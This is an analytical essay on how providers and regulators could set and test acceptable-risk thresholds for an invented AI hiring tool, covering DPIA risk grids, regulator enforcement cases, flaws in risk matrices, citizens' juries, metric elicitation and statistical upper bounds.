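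On the ICO's grid, a remote chance of serious harm is a low risk. The EU's regulators are stricter. According to EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), a risk may be unacceptable because its consequences would be extremely serious, however unlikely it is. An employer could therefore give the same leak the same likelihood and severity in London and Paris, but find it acceptable only in London.

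ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a formula in 2013 for rating data breaches that have already happened, so it needs no estimate of likelihood:

severity = data context × ease of identification + circumstances of the breach

The data context score runs from 1 for simple data, such as contact details, to 4 for sensitive data, such as health records, and the assessor can adjust it. Ease of identification runs from 0.25 to 1. The circumstances add points, for example 0.25 if the data went to known recipients and 0.5 if someone acted maliciously. A total below 2 is rated low, 2 to just under 3 medium, 3 to just under 4 high, and 4 or more very high.

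Suppose an employee of the provider emails 400 applicants' interview summaries, with names and notes about illness, to the wrong employer. The severity is 4 × 1 + 0.25 = 4.25, which is very high. If the summaries had identified applicants only by random reference numbers, the severity would be 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25, which is low. The lower score reflects a safeguard that does help. But the score would be the same for 4 applicants as for 400, because ENISA has assessors flag breaches that affect more than 100 people instead of raising the score. There is also no evidence that exposing a health record is four times as bad as exposing an address.

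### Rating illness inferred from a gap in a CV

Suppose the invented tool's ranking model has learned from old hiring decisions to associate long gaps in a CV with illness, and marks applicants down for them. To estimate the likelihood, the provider takes 100 CVs that made the shortlist and adds an unexplained gap of 18 months to each. Thirty then fall below the cutoff.

Severity is harder to settle. If the applicant is refused the job, the harm is probably level 3, because CNIL's examples for that level include refusal of employment. But the tool has also profiled her inaccurately, which is a level 2 example. An assessor using the ICO's grid would rate the risk high if they called this "serious harm" and medium if they called it "some impact". An assessor who rated it medium would not have to consult the regulator, even if the employer added no safeguards.

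Suppose the employer chooses the higher level. The provider then removes employment dates before ranking and gives the model only the total length of relevant experience. In a new test, 2 of the 100 CVs fall below the cutoff.

| | Before the safeguard | After the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| CVs that fall below the cutoff | 30 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| CNIL severity | 3 | 3 |
| CNIL likelihood | 3 | 2 |
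| ICO severity | Serious harm | Serious harm |
| ICO likelihood | Reasonable possibility | Remote |
| ICO risk rating | High | Low |

The severity stays the same because the safeguard makes the harm less likely but no milder when it happens. The final rating also depends on the assessor treating 2% as "remote", and the grid doesn't give percentages for its labels. If the assessor called 2% a "reasonable possibility", the rating would still be high, because the grid has no medium rating for serious harm.

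If 10,000 applicants with gaps would otherwise make the shortlist each year, the tool would still wrongly exclude about 200 of them. The grid gives the same "low" rating for 200 people as for two. The EDPB partly addresses this with "modulating factors", which can raise or lower a rating. They include a very large number of people and people in a position of dependency, such as workers. But there is no rule for how many people raise a rating one level, so two careful employers could reach different ratings from the same test.

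### Assessments that regulators challenged

In October 2023, the ICO issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over its DPIA for My AI, a chatbot in Snap's messaging app Snapchat. Snap had assessed the chatbot before making it available to all its UK users that April. The ICO's provisional view was that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks of generative AI, particularly for children aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering My AI in the UK until it completed an adequate assessment.

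In May 2024 the ICO closed the case after it concluded that Snap's revised DPIA complied with the law. By then the chatbot had been available to all UK users for about a year. The dispute was about how thoroughly Snap had examined the risks, and the ICO did not set a level of risk that other chatbot providers could use as a threshold.

Spain's regulator has fined organisations, including FC Barcelona, for poor assessments. The club used face and voice recognition when it updated its membership records in 2023, according to datenschutz notizen's *Spanish AEDP v FC Barcelona*. PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment* puts the number of members at roughly 143,000. Rijo reports that the club rated 14 of 17 risks as low.

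Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program* reports that Aena is appealing a €10 million fine for an incomplete DPIA for facial-recognition boarding. Aena argued that passengers had volunteered. The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025) reports that the regulator still suspended the system until the company completes a lawful DPIA. A regulator can therefore stop a system without deciding how much risk would be acceptable, because an inadequate assessment is itself a violation.

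### A common template and other reforms

In March 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft template for DPIAs across the EU. It separates harms that occur when a system works as designed from those caused by accidents and attacks, which solves the problem with CNIL's burglary examples. The illness inference would go in the first group and the misdirected email in the second. The controller rates each risk before and after additional safeguards, then rejects the processing, approves it with or without conditions, or consults the regulator.

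EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) also has a field for "risk acceptance levels", where the controller would enter its acceptability threshold. Controllers may choose their own method, often with two to five levels on each scale, so a "3" may be the worst possible rating at one employer and the middle one at another.

The EDPB took comments on its common DPIA template until 9 June. National regulators then plan to adopt the final version as their only template or make their own templates compatible with it (EDPB, 2026). The law firm Matheson says in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* (2026) that using the template is voluntary for now but may become mandatory, and advises companies to compare it with their own forms. The Commission's digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed in November 2025, would replace the national lists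 of processing that needs a DPIA with EU-wide ones and introduce a common template and method. A common method could make ratings easier to compare, but it would not by itself determine which ratings are acceptable.

DPIAs may also become more common among large online platforms, which must look for systemic risks under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). A platform that finds such risks will probably need a DPIA too, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026).

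A bill from Britain's previous government would have replaced DPIAs with simpler assessments and made consultation with the regulator optional, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the duty to carry out DPIAs. The ICO is reviewing its guidance because of the Act, so its grid may change.

### Assessments built for rights

Article 27 of the AI Act sets out a similar assessment, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The organisation using a high-risk system describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if a harm occurs. It then notifies the market surveillance authority. Unlike the DPIA, which has one pass/fail threshold, the FRIA sets no level of residual risk at which the organisation must stop or ask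 for advice.

The FRIA duty also applies to fewer organisations. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, recounts that the European Parliament wanted every organisation using a high-risk system to carry out a FRIA, but that negotiators limited the duty mainly to public bodies and private companies providing public services. The duty also covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A city council that used the invented tool would need both a DPIA and a FRIA, while most private employers would need only a DPIA. For organisations that need both, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines them in a 64-page document.

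Gill-Pedro argues that the duty is a minimum and that public authorities may go beyond it. On this reading, the council could assess the tool more strictly than Article 27 requires and refuse to use it, even if the provider had met all its obligations. A public employer could therefore apply a lower threshold for harm than the provider did. A private employer can also refuse, since it has no obligation to buy the tool.

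The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 as a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors study the context, involve the people affected, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them, and they repeat this as the system changes. They consider how grave a harm is, how many people it affects, whether it is reversible and how probable it is.

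Considering reversibility separately improves on a single severity level. An employer can still interview an applicant the invented tool wrongly excluded if someone notices within a week, but nobody can make a recruiter forget an illness the tool revealed. The assessor still has to decide whether a mild, permanent harm is worse than a grave, temporary one. An earlier proposal for HUDERIA, from the Alan Turing Institute in 2022, did this by adding up scores for gravity, the number of people affected and likelihood.

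In *Assessing the (Severity of) Impacts on Fundamental Rights*, the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos propose criteria for grading how seriously a system affects a right. These are useful because the law requires such grading without explaining how to do it. Two assessors who consider the same criteria may still reach different answers.

Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, propose an assessment without scores. Assessors would describe increasingly specific situations in which someone might use a system, identify the rights it would promote or harm in each, and resolve conflicts through proportionality. Each conclusion is "defeasible", meaning it stands until a new fact overturns it. For the invented tool, an assessor might conclude that removing employment dates is enough, but would have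 to drop that conclusion if a test showed that the model could reconstruct the gaps from graduation years. The approach would require a lot of direct reasoning about rights, which Ferrigno and colleagues concede companies, especially small ones, may be unprepared to do.

### How a grid can rank harms wrongly

Many industries use grids like the ICO's. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a grid can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

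Suppose, purely for illustration, that severity had a score out of 100. On the ICO's grid, "remote" means a probability below 10% and "more likely than not" means above 50%. "Minimal impact" means a severity below 20 and "serious harm" means above 60. Three harms could then come out like this:

| Harm | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Grid rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | 61 | 6.7 | High |
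| B | 49% | 59 | 28.9 | Medium |
| C | 9% | 100 | 9.0 | Low |

Harm A has the smallest product but the highest rating. An employer that followed the grid would spend its money on A first, although B's product is more than four times as large.

Cox calculated that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The errors are worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones are frequent, and a grid can then do worse than choosing at random. Data protection often has this pattern, with many small intrusions every day and an occasional disastrous leak.

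A defender of grids could fairly object to the table above that privacy intrusion has no severity score out of 100, so there is no correct order for the grid to get wrong. But then there is also no reason to think the grid's order is right when it compares an intrusion with a biased ranking.

#### Arithmetic with levels

According to the EDPB, risk is usually "likelihood × severity", with levels such as low, medium and high. These levels can't be multiplied or added until someone assigns them numbers. A four-level scale only ranks its levels, so the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 represent it as faithfully as 1, 2, 3, 4.

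The choice can change the result. Suppose harm X has likelihood 1 and severity 4, while harm Y has 3 for both.

| Numbers given to the four levels | X | Y | Worse harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Y |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 4 + 4 = 8 | X |

Multiplying the levels doesn't avoid the problem. With the usual numbers, a harm with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6, and X scores 4. If the top level counts as 10 instead of 4, X scores 10 and ranks higher. Alexy's weight formula has the same weakness, which appeared when its top grade changed from 4 to 5.

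If one harm is at least as likely and at least as severe as another, and higher on one of the two scales, it ranks higher whatever numbers anyone assigns to the levels. On a four-by-four grid, this rule settles the order of 84 of the 120 possible pairs of cells. In the other 36, one harm is more likely and the other more severe, so their order depends on the numbers.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for ranking types of AI harm by ordered severity levels instead of exact scores, so nobody has to say how much worse a political harm is than a financial one. On such data, the measure gives results equivalent to those of an existing index that averages the ranks of incidents. But averaging ranks still makes an assumption about spacing, because it treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from level 3 to level 4.

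#### Whether assessors agree

Better arithmetic would not help much if people rated the same harm differently. David Ball and John Watt tested whether they do in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), using hazards from travel and public leisure. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings stayed widely scattered even after the assessors had plenty of time to reflect and learn. Ball and Watt traced the differences partly to people's beliefs and worldviews.

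Those hazards could at least cause injuries, which people find easier to compare than affronts to dignity. Vei and colleagues cite research in which curators of an AI incident database often rated the same incident's severity differently, partly because they had incomplete information. They also cite a study in which paid annotators disagreed about whether nearly identical tweets were hate speech or merely offensive. None of this research measured agreement between people carrying out DPIAs, but it gives little reason to expect their ratings would match.

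### What a written record adds

Defenders of DPIAs often argue that the rating matters less than the reasons behind it. An employer that has to explain in writing why it needs employment dates may realise that it doesn't need them. If it goes ahead, a regulator can check its explanation. Snap revised its assessment after the ICO challenged it, and the Spanish regulator could find fault with FC Barcelona's assessment because the club had written one.

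This defence is convincing only if somebody competent reads the document. The Article 29 Working Party recommends publishing at least a summary, but controllers can keep the whole DPIA private, and applicants will rarely see the reasons for a rating that affects them. A longer form may not produce better reasons. CEDPO, a federation of data protection officers, responded to the EDPB's template by warning against treating a DPIA mainly as a legal report. It wants product and technical staff to use DPIAs to reduce risks in practice, with more detail for complex or high-risk processing.

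A provider or employer can also avoid the objections about arithmetic by using a grid without adding or multiplying the ratings. Before anyone rates the invented tool, the provider or employer would write down an example from hiring for each level and list the combinations of likelihood and severity that it accepts. That list is its acceptability threshold. Two people would then rate each harm separately. If they disagreed, the higher rating would stand until they resolved the disagreement and recorded their reasons.

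The list of acceptable combinations of severity and likelihood has to be consistent, so an employer that accepts one combination must also accept any other that is no higher on either scale. On a four-by-four grid, 70 lists meet this rule, from accepting nothing to accepting everything. One employer might never accept level 4 severity, while another accepts it when the likelihood is negligible. Both can be consistent, and neither the GDPR nor the regulators' scales determine which is right.

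## Asking affected people where the threshold should lie

Two careful employers can give a harm the same rating and still disagree about whether that rating is acceptable, and no further measurement would settle the disagreement. When no fact determines the threshold, the people who would bear the harm have a strong claim to help set it. An applicant wrongly screened out by the hypothetical hiring tool loses more than the manager who approved it, and she gets none of the revenue.

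The psychologist Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, proposed that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis sums gains and losses across everyone, so it can approve a technology that makes most people slightly better off and a few miserable. Under Fischhoff's principle, the invented tool would be acceptable only if each mother with a career gap benefited overall, perhaps because it also got her more interviews, even if employers gained more than these mothers lost. Fischhoff doubts that experts can answer for the public, because they disagree about what the public wants and can easily report what they would like it to want.

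He would have a sample of citizens work out general rules for acceptable trade-offs, which scientists would then apply to particular technologies. He does not propose that everyone vote on every technology. Few people have time to form a view on each one, and anyone with a personal veto would have a reason to demand more compensation than they need.

### What people tolerate and what they say they would accept

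We can learn about people's values without asking them by looking at the risks they already live with, which economists call their revealed preferences. In 1969 Chauncey Starr used this method to estimate how much risk people accept for a given benefit. As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he assumed that society had found roughly the best balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. Starr concluded that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit, and that for the same benefit they accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives.

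Doubts about Starr's assumptions led Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues to study expressed preferences by asking people directly. In 1978 they had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high and saw little connection between the size of a risk and its benefits. If they were right, society had not found the best balance between risk and benefit. As Starr had found, they accepted more risk from activities they considered beneficial. But Slovic and colleagues report that what people accept depends on familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe, as well as on whether the risk is voluntary.

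Revealed preferences are an even worse guide to non-physical harms. A million applicants might agree to an interview with the invented tool because the employer offers no other kind. Their agreement shows that they want a job, but it is little evidence of how much intrusion they find acceptable. A threshold based on it would also loosen as applicants lost alternatives, a problem shared by willingness to pay.

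Asking has a different weakness, which is that people may not have an answer yet. Fischhoff warns that a survey can present a passing thought as a deeply held value. He would have researchers help people understand the issue and think it through, even though survey interviewers normally try not to influence respondents. He adds that the answers need not be exact. If jurors' proposed limits range from 1 to 10 pregnancy inferences per 1,000 interviews, a tool that makes 30 exceeds every limit and one that makes 0.5 meets them all. The provider has to resolve the disagreement only if its tool's rate falls within that range.

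### Citizens' juries

Citizens' juries are a form of deliberative elicitation, which means obtaining a threshold from people who have learned about the question and discussed it together. Two UK juries considered a problem close to that of the invented tool, namely whether an AI system should explain its decisions if this makes it less accurate. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe how the juries worked:

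1. From 451 applicants, the organisers chose 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry. The jurors roughly matched the English population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment, and in their existing views on automated decisions. Each received £500 for five days, plus £25 for expenses.
2. Expert witnesses gave evidence and answered questions. Some were neutral and others argued for a position. An independent panel of three checked the materials for bias.
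3. In small groups, jurors discussed the advantages and disadvantages of three systems in each of four settings.
4. They then voted anonymously and could give up to three reasons.

System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

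| Setting | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors cared most about accuracy when an error could kill someone or waste a kidney. Accuracy mattered less to them in recruitment, because they doubted that there was always one best person for the job. They also thought an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time. Separate juries run by RSA, a British charity, also worried that AI could leave hiring decisions unexplained. A provider that applied a threshold from medicine to recruitment would therefore be using the wrong threshold, at least by these jurors' standards.

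The recruitment verdict was also the least stable. Both juries heard the same evidence, but Coventry gave 14 of its 18 votes to system B, while Manchester split its votes equally among the three systems. People who spend five days together influence one another, so 18 votes from one jury are weaker evidence of public opinion than votes from 18 people who have never met.

The choice of witnesses may have mattered too. Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney, but the witnesses on recruitment were recruitment agency staff, who would use such a system rather than be judged by it. The provider of the invented tool should invite rejected applicants to give evidence. It would also need to ask a more detailed question, because a vote for system B does not show how much accuracy the jurors would give up for a better explanation.

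The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, gave its Citizens' Biometrics Council a broader task. It asked the council's 50 members of the public what "is or isn't OK" in the use of technologies such as face and voice recognition. They spent 60 hours in workshops between February and October 2020, first in person in Bristol and Manchester and then online (Peppin, 2021, *The Citizens' Biometrics Council*).

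Some members proposed numbers. One recommendation called for 99% accuracy in police use and at least 95% elsewhere, while another called for 100%. The organisers published both because they wanted to record the full range of views, not reach a consensus. Neither recommendation defines accuracy, and the definition matters. If police are looking for 10 people in a crowd of 100,000, a system that never reports a match is right about 99.99% of the crowd but useless to the police. A system that wrongly flags 1% of the crowd could be described as 99% accurate, but it would put about 1,000 innocent people under suspicion.

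The members' conditions were more useful than their figures. They wanted an independent body with power to license and penalise companies, a ban on large-scale use until new laws were in place, and a real choice about taking part. Several pointed out that an opt-out is not a real choice if people lose access to a service by using it. That objection applies directly to a job interview, however accurate the system is.

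### Recovering weights from choices

Computer scientists have developed a method called metric elicitation for people who cannot put a number on their values. A person chooses between two versions of a system, and an algorithm works out what weights would explain the choices. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, introduced it for different kinds of error. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended it to disparities between groups. In its simplest form, the person's view of a system is:

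cost = (1 − λ) × error rate + λ × disparity

The weight λ (lambda) is 0 for someone who cares only about errors and 1 for someone who cares only about disparities. Suppose version P of the invented tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and the rate for women is 8 percentage points higher than the rate for men. The provider offers an applicant three alternatives, one at a time:

| Alternative to P | Error rate | Disparity | Her choice | What it implies |
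|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 15% | 3 points | Q | λ is above 0.5 |
| R | 16% | 6 points | P | λ is below 0.75 |
| S | 15% | 5 points | P | λ is below 0.625 |

In the first comparison, the combined harm is 10 − 2λ for P and 15 − 12λ for Q, so she prefers Q only if λ is above 0.5. Each answer halves the possible range of λ. After three answers, λ lies between 0.5 and 0.625, so she considers a point of disparity between 1 and 1.7 times as bad as a point of error. Seven answers would narrow the range to less than 0.01.

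The full method of Hiranandani and colleagues has separate weights for each kind of error and each pair of groups, so it needs more questions. Six ethnic groups, for example, make 15 pairs. The algorithm can still work if some answers are mistaken, but people may tire of comparing tables of percentages.

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) ran the first test with real people, a small one in which ten participants chose between systems for diagnosing cancer. They then used the weights recovered from each participant's choices to predict 15 further choices. The predictions were right at least 87% of the time for nine participants and 73% for the other. All ten thought a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. Their weights imply answers ranging from about 1.8 times to about 31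 times, even though all ten were graduates in their twenties. The method can reveal such disagreement, but it cannot show whose weights the provider should use.

It also assumes that a person has a fixed exchange rate between the two harms, which philosophers of incommensurability dispute. The algorithm will still assign a λ to someone who thinks that no gain in accuracy justifies discrimination, and the provider could then use it to make the trade she rejects. λ also only ranks the versions, and the best of them may still be unacceptable to her, so the provider should let her answer "neither".

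Who is asked matters just as much. Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that a company could let a whole population of users decide, by releasing two versions and seeing which one people engage with more. For the invented tool, this would again rely on revealed preferences, and it might favor a chatbot that pressed applicants to keep talking.

### Surveys and expert panels

Surveys reach more people than juries but usually give them less time to think. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) describes a survey about using generative AI to resolve legal conflicts. Respondents rated the risks in a scenario, said how far they accepted them for two types of legal task, and explained the trade-offs they had made. On five-point scales, the risks averaged 3.02 for severity and 3.62 for magnitude. These ratings can show which uses worry people most, but a provider can't convert them into a maximum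 error rate.

People's answers also depend on how specific the question is. In an ICO survey, 63% of people were comfortable with police using face recognition, but 78% were comfortable with its use to find missing people. A provider that asked only about "AI in hiring" would learn little about whether applicants accept a tool that guesses at illness from gaps in a CV.

Online dialogues let large numbers of people respond to one another's ideas. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. This produced a list of principles, such as impartiality, rather than levels of risk. A similar exercise could help the provider learn which harms applicants want limited before it asks a smaller jury where to set the limits.

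Experts are more willing to give numbers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts estimated that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm.

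The experts estimated how likely these outcomes are, but not what likelihood would be acceptable. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks and say it is not an objective threshold. They also acknowledge that the lack of a common unit is a problem for their definition of catastrophe. If a loss of $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths, each death counts for $100,000, about a ninetieth of the value that US agencies use. Small changes to such definitions could move some risks across the 10% level.

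The public can disagree with experts about a risk without being misinformed. Slovic and colleagues found that experts' ratings of risk closely follow the number of deaths per year. Laypeople can estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but they also consider other things when rating risk, such as the threat to future generations. The provider should therefore ask experts how often the invented tool reveals a pregnancy, and ask applicants what rate would be too high.

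### A number, a ranking, a veto or reasons

A provider can ask a jury for several kinds of answer, each suited to a different part of the decision. A number is the easiest kind to test against, but people find it the hardest to give. The provider can help by explaining what a given number would mean in practice, such as how many applicants the tool could mislead each year and still pass. Ranking harms or choosing between two versions of the tool is easier, and still shows which harms people consider worse.

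A veto sets an absolute limit, so it suits functions that people want to rule out altogether, such as inferring emotions from an applicant's words. Jurors' reasons are useful because they still apply when the product changes. If jurors reject a version because applicants cannot challenge its summaries, the provider knows that making the summaries more accurate will not satisfy them.

For the invented tool, it would make sense to ask jurors first for their reasons and vetoes, and then to choose between versions that respect those vetoes. The provider could use their choices to draft a numerical threshold, then show the same jurors the draft with an example of a tool that just passes and one that just fails. If they would reject the tool that just passes, the draft is too loose.

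### Framing, minorities and participation for show

The wording of a question can reverse the answer. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as letting 400 people die, only 22% preferred it. A juror might accept a tool that "tells the truth in 99% of interviews" and reject one that "misleads 1,000 applicants a year", although both descriptions can fit the same tool. The provider should show jurors both descriptions. If their verdict still depends on which one comes first, they have not settled on a threshold, and the provider should use the stricter answer until they do.

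A majority can outvote a minority on harms that only the minority will suffer. If a group makes up 4% of the population, a randomly chosen jury of 18 has a 48% chance of including none of its members. Even a jury selected to match the population would include only one.

To try to correct for this, the Biometrics Council held separate workshops for people from minority ethnic groups, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people, with seven to twelve members in each group. Peppin explains that the groups helped decide what the Council should discuss and later reviewed its findings, and that at least one person from each group also joined the Council. The groups could influence the agenda but could not block a recommendation.

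The provider could go further and let a group veto a threshold for a harm that falls mainly on its members. Fischhoff worries that people will use vetoes to bargain for more than they need. He proposes counting only "reasonable" attitudes to risk and leaving out both extremes. That could exclude the people with the best reason to worry, because someone who has lost several jobs to discrimination may look unusually averse to it. A better safeguard would require the group to explain how the threshold fails to protect its members, and let an independent person check that the explanation concerns this harm and not an unrelated demand.

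However, if a jury accepts something the law forbids, such as some forms of discrimination, the provider still has to follow the law. Jurors may also have preferences that should not count, such as wanting looser protection for a group they dislike. Fischhoff would have a public agency decide which considerations are legitimate and let citizens decide how much weight each one deserves.

Participation can also be for show. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They pointed out that companies can use people's contributions without recognising them as work, or consult people without giving them any lasting influence. A provider could hold a jury on the wording of its consent notice without ever asking whether applicants want the tool, and then advertise the tool as designed with the public. Officials may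 go ahead even when a standing body objects, as they did with Amsterdam's participation council.

The UK juries had some protection against this. The people who ran them did not analyse the jurors' reasons, and the organisers published the materials. The ICO helped pay for the juries and used the findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. In November 2022, the ICO also returned to members of the Biometrics Council to ask about its proposed approach to regulating biometric data, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023). The provider of the invented tool could show it is serious by promising, before the jury meets, to adopt the verdict or publish its reasons for refusing.

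### When a majority accepts every harm and nobody accepts the tool

Even with fair wording, a representative jury and a sincere provider, the votes may not combine into a sensible verdict. Suppose three jurors judge the invented tool on three harms, and each juror would reject a tool that fails on even one of them.

| | Discrimination | Privacy intrusion | Manipulation | Whole tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
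| Juror 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Reject |
| Juror 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Reject |
| Juror 3 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Reject |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Pass | Reject |

The tool passes on all three harms by two votes to one if the provider counts the votes on each harm separately, but all three jurors reject it if the provider counts their votes on the whole tool. Both results follow from the same judgments, and no juror has made a mistake, so the provider could choose the result it wants by choosing which votes to count.

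Asking jurors for numbers does not avoid the problem. Suppose each juror would allow 1 case per 1,000 interviews of the harm they care about most and 10 cases of each of the other two. The median limit is then 10 for every harm. A tool that causes 5 cases of each harm per 1,000 interviews is within all three medians but exceeds every juror's limit for the harm they care about most.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can solve this problem completely. If a rule allows jurors to hold any consistent opinions, counts every juror equally and treats every question the same way, it will sometimes fail to give a complete and consistent verdict. Every remedy therefore gives up at least one of these properties.

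One remedy is for jurors to vote only on the whole tool. The result then matches their unanimous rejection, but the provider doesn't learn what to fix. If the provider fixed only discrimination, juror 1 would accept the tool, but it would still lose by two votes to one.

Another approach is to accept the majority's view on each harm. A defender could say that every objection to the tool is a minority opinion, and that a decision should follow from reasons most jurors share. That may suit a court, which has to explain its judgment. But none of these jurors accepts the tool, so the approach is harder to defend when the jury was meant to find out whether people accept it.

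The provider could also require more than a simple majority on each harm. With 18 jurors and all four harms, it could fail the tool if more than two jurors fail it on any one of them. If a tool passes, at most eight jurors will have failed it on any harm, so at least ten will have accepted it on all four. The drawback is that three jurors can block a tool that the other 15 accept. That seems reasonable for a threshold meant to protect people from harm, provided that the three have to give their reasons and the provider can return with an improved version.

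Discussion may also help, because juror 1 might persuade the others that the tool discriminates. But jurors who understand one another perfectly may still disagree, so the provider needs to choose the voting rule before they meet.

### Who may set the threshold

The provider knows the invented tool best and is responsible under the AI Act for judging the residual risk, but it also earns more if the threshold is loose. Saeri and colleagues found that experts consider users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, but hold developers and public authorities most responsible for addressing them. Developers therefore make many of the decisions while other people bear much of the harm.

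Sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define thresholds for severe risks. Raman and colleagues note that the pledge stresses input from a range of trusted actors, and they recommend deliberation among many kinds of stakeholders. But when Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks, they found no evidence that one particular developer had asked the public what level of risk it would accept, or had asked regulators for guidance on the question.

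Standards bodies can write a method that every provider follows, but their committees consist largely of technical experts and company representatives, whom the public did not choose. It may therefore have been wise to leave acceptable levels of risk out of prEN 18228. A regulator has a better claim to set the threshold, because it acts under laws that an elected parliament passed and can hold competing providers to the same one. However, it may lack the time to study each product, and a new government can reverse its policy, as the US government has done with disparate impact.

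Affected people have the best claim to judge how bad a harm is, but they cannot settle the threshold alone. Applicants for warehouse jobs may not know what matters to applicants for management jobs, and neither group is accountable to the employers and other workers whom a strict threshold would affect. A jury of eighteen also has no authority over the millions of people who did not choose its members.

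These claims concern different parts of the decision, so they can be combined. Parliament and the regulator would set the absolute limits and decide which considerations count. A jury of applicants would decide how to trade off harms within those limits, and the provider would turn the jury's decisions into tests. The regulator could convene one jury for all hiring tools of the same kind, which would stop each provider from choosing a lenient one and would spread the cost. Paying 18 jurors at the UK rate would cost £9,450, and staff and witnesses would cost much more.

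Until a regulator does this, the provider of the invented tool has to convene its own jury or decide without one. It may set a stricter threshold than the jurors ask for, but to set a looser one it should have to persuade someone who does not profit from the tool. The provider remains legally responsible for the result, and the approval of 18 jurors is not a defense if the tool is unlawful.

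## Testing against several thresholds and reaching one decision

Once the provider has fixed its thresholds, it tests the invented hiring tool on a sample of interviews. The tool may do better or worse on this sample than it will with real applicants, so the provider needs a rule for when a result is good enough. It also needs a rule for combining results, because the tool may meet some thresholds and miss others. It should choose both rules before it sees any results.

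### The average estimate and the upper bound

Suppose checkers read 1,000 randomly chosen interviews and find a relevant false statement in 3 of them. The average estimate is 0.3%, well below the 1% threshold, but another 1,000 interviews might contain 1 falsehood or 7. The provider can allow for this by calculating an upper bound. It looks for the true rate p at which so few falsehoods would turn up only 5% of the time:

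Pr[3 or fewer in 1,000 interviews, if the true rate is p] = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.77%

The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is below 1%, so the tool meets the threshold. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains how the Clopper-Pearson method applies to harmful outputs from language models.

Comparing the average estimate with the threshold lets too many bad tools through, although it is simpler than using the upper bound. A tool with a true falsehood rate of 1.2% has about a 35% chance of showing 10 or fewer falsehoods in 1,000 interviews, which is low enough to pass if the average estimate is used. To pass if the upper bound is used, it would have to show 4 or fewer, which happens less than 1% of the time.

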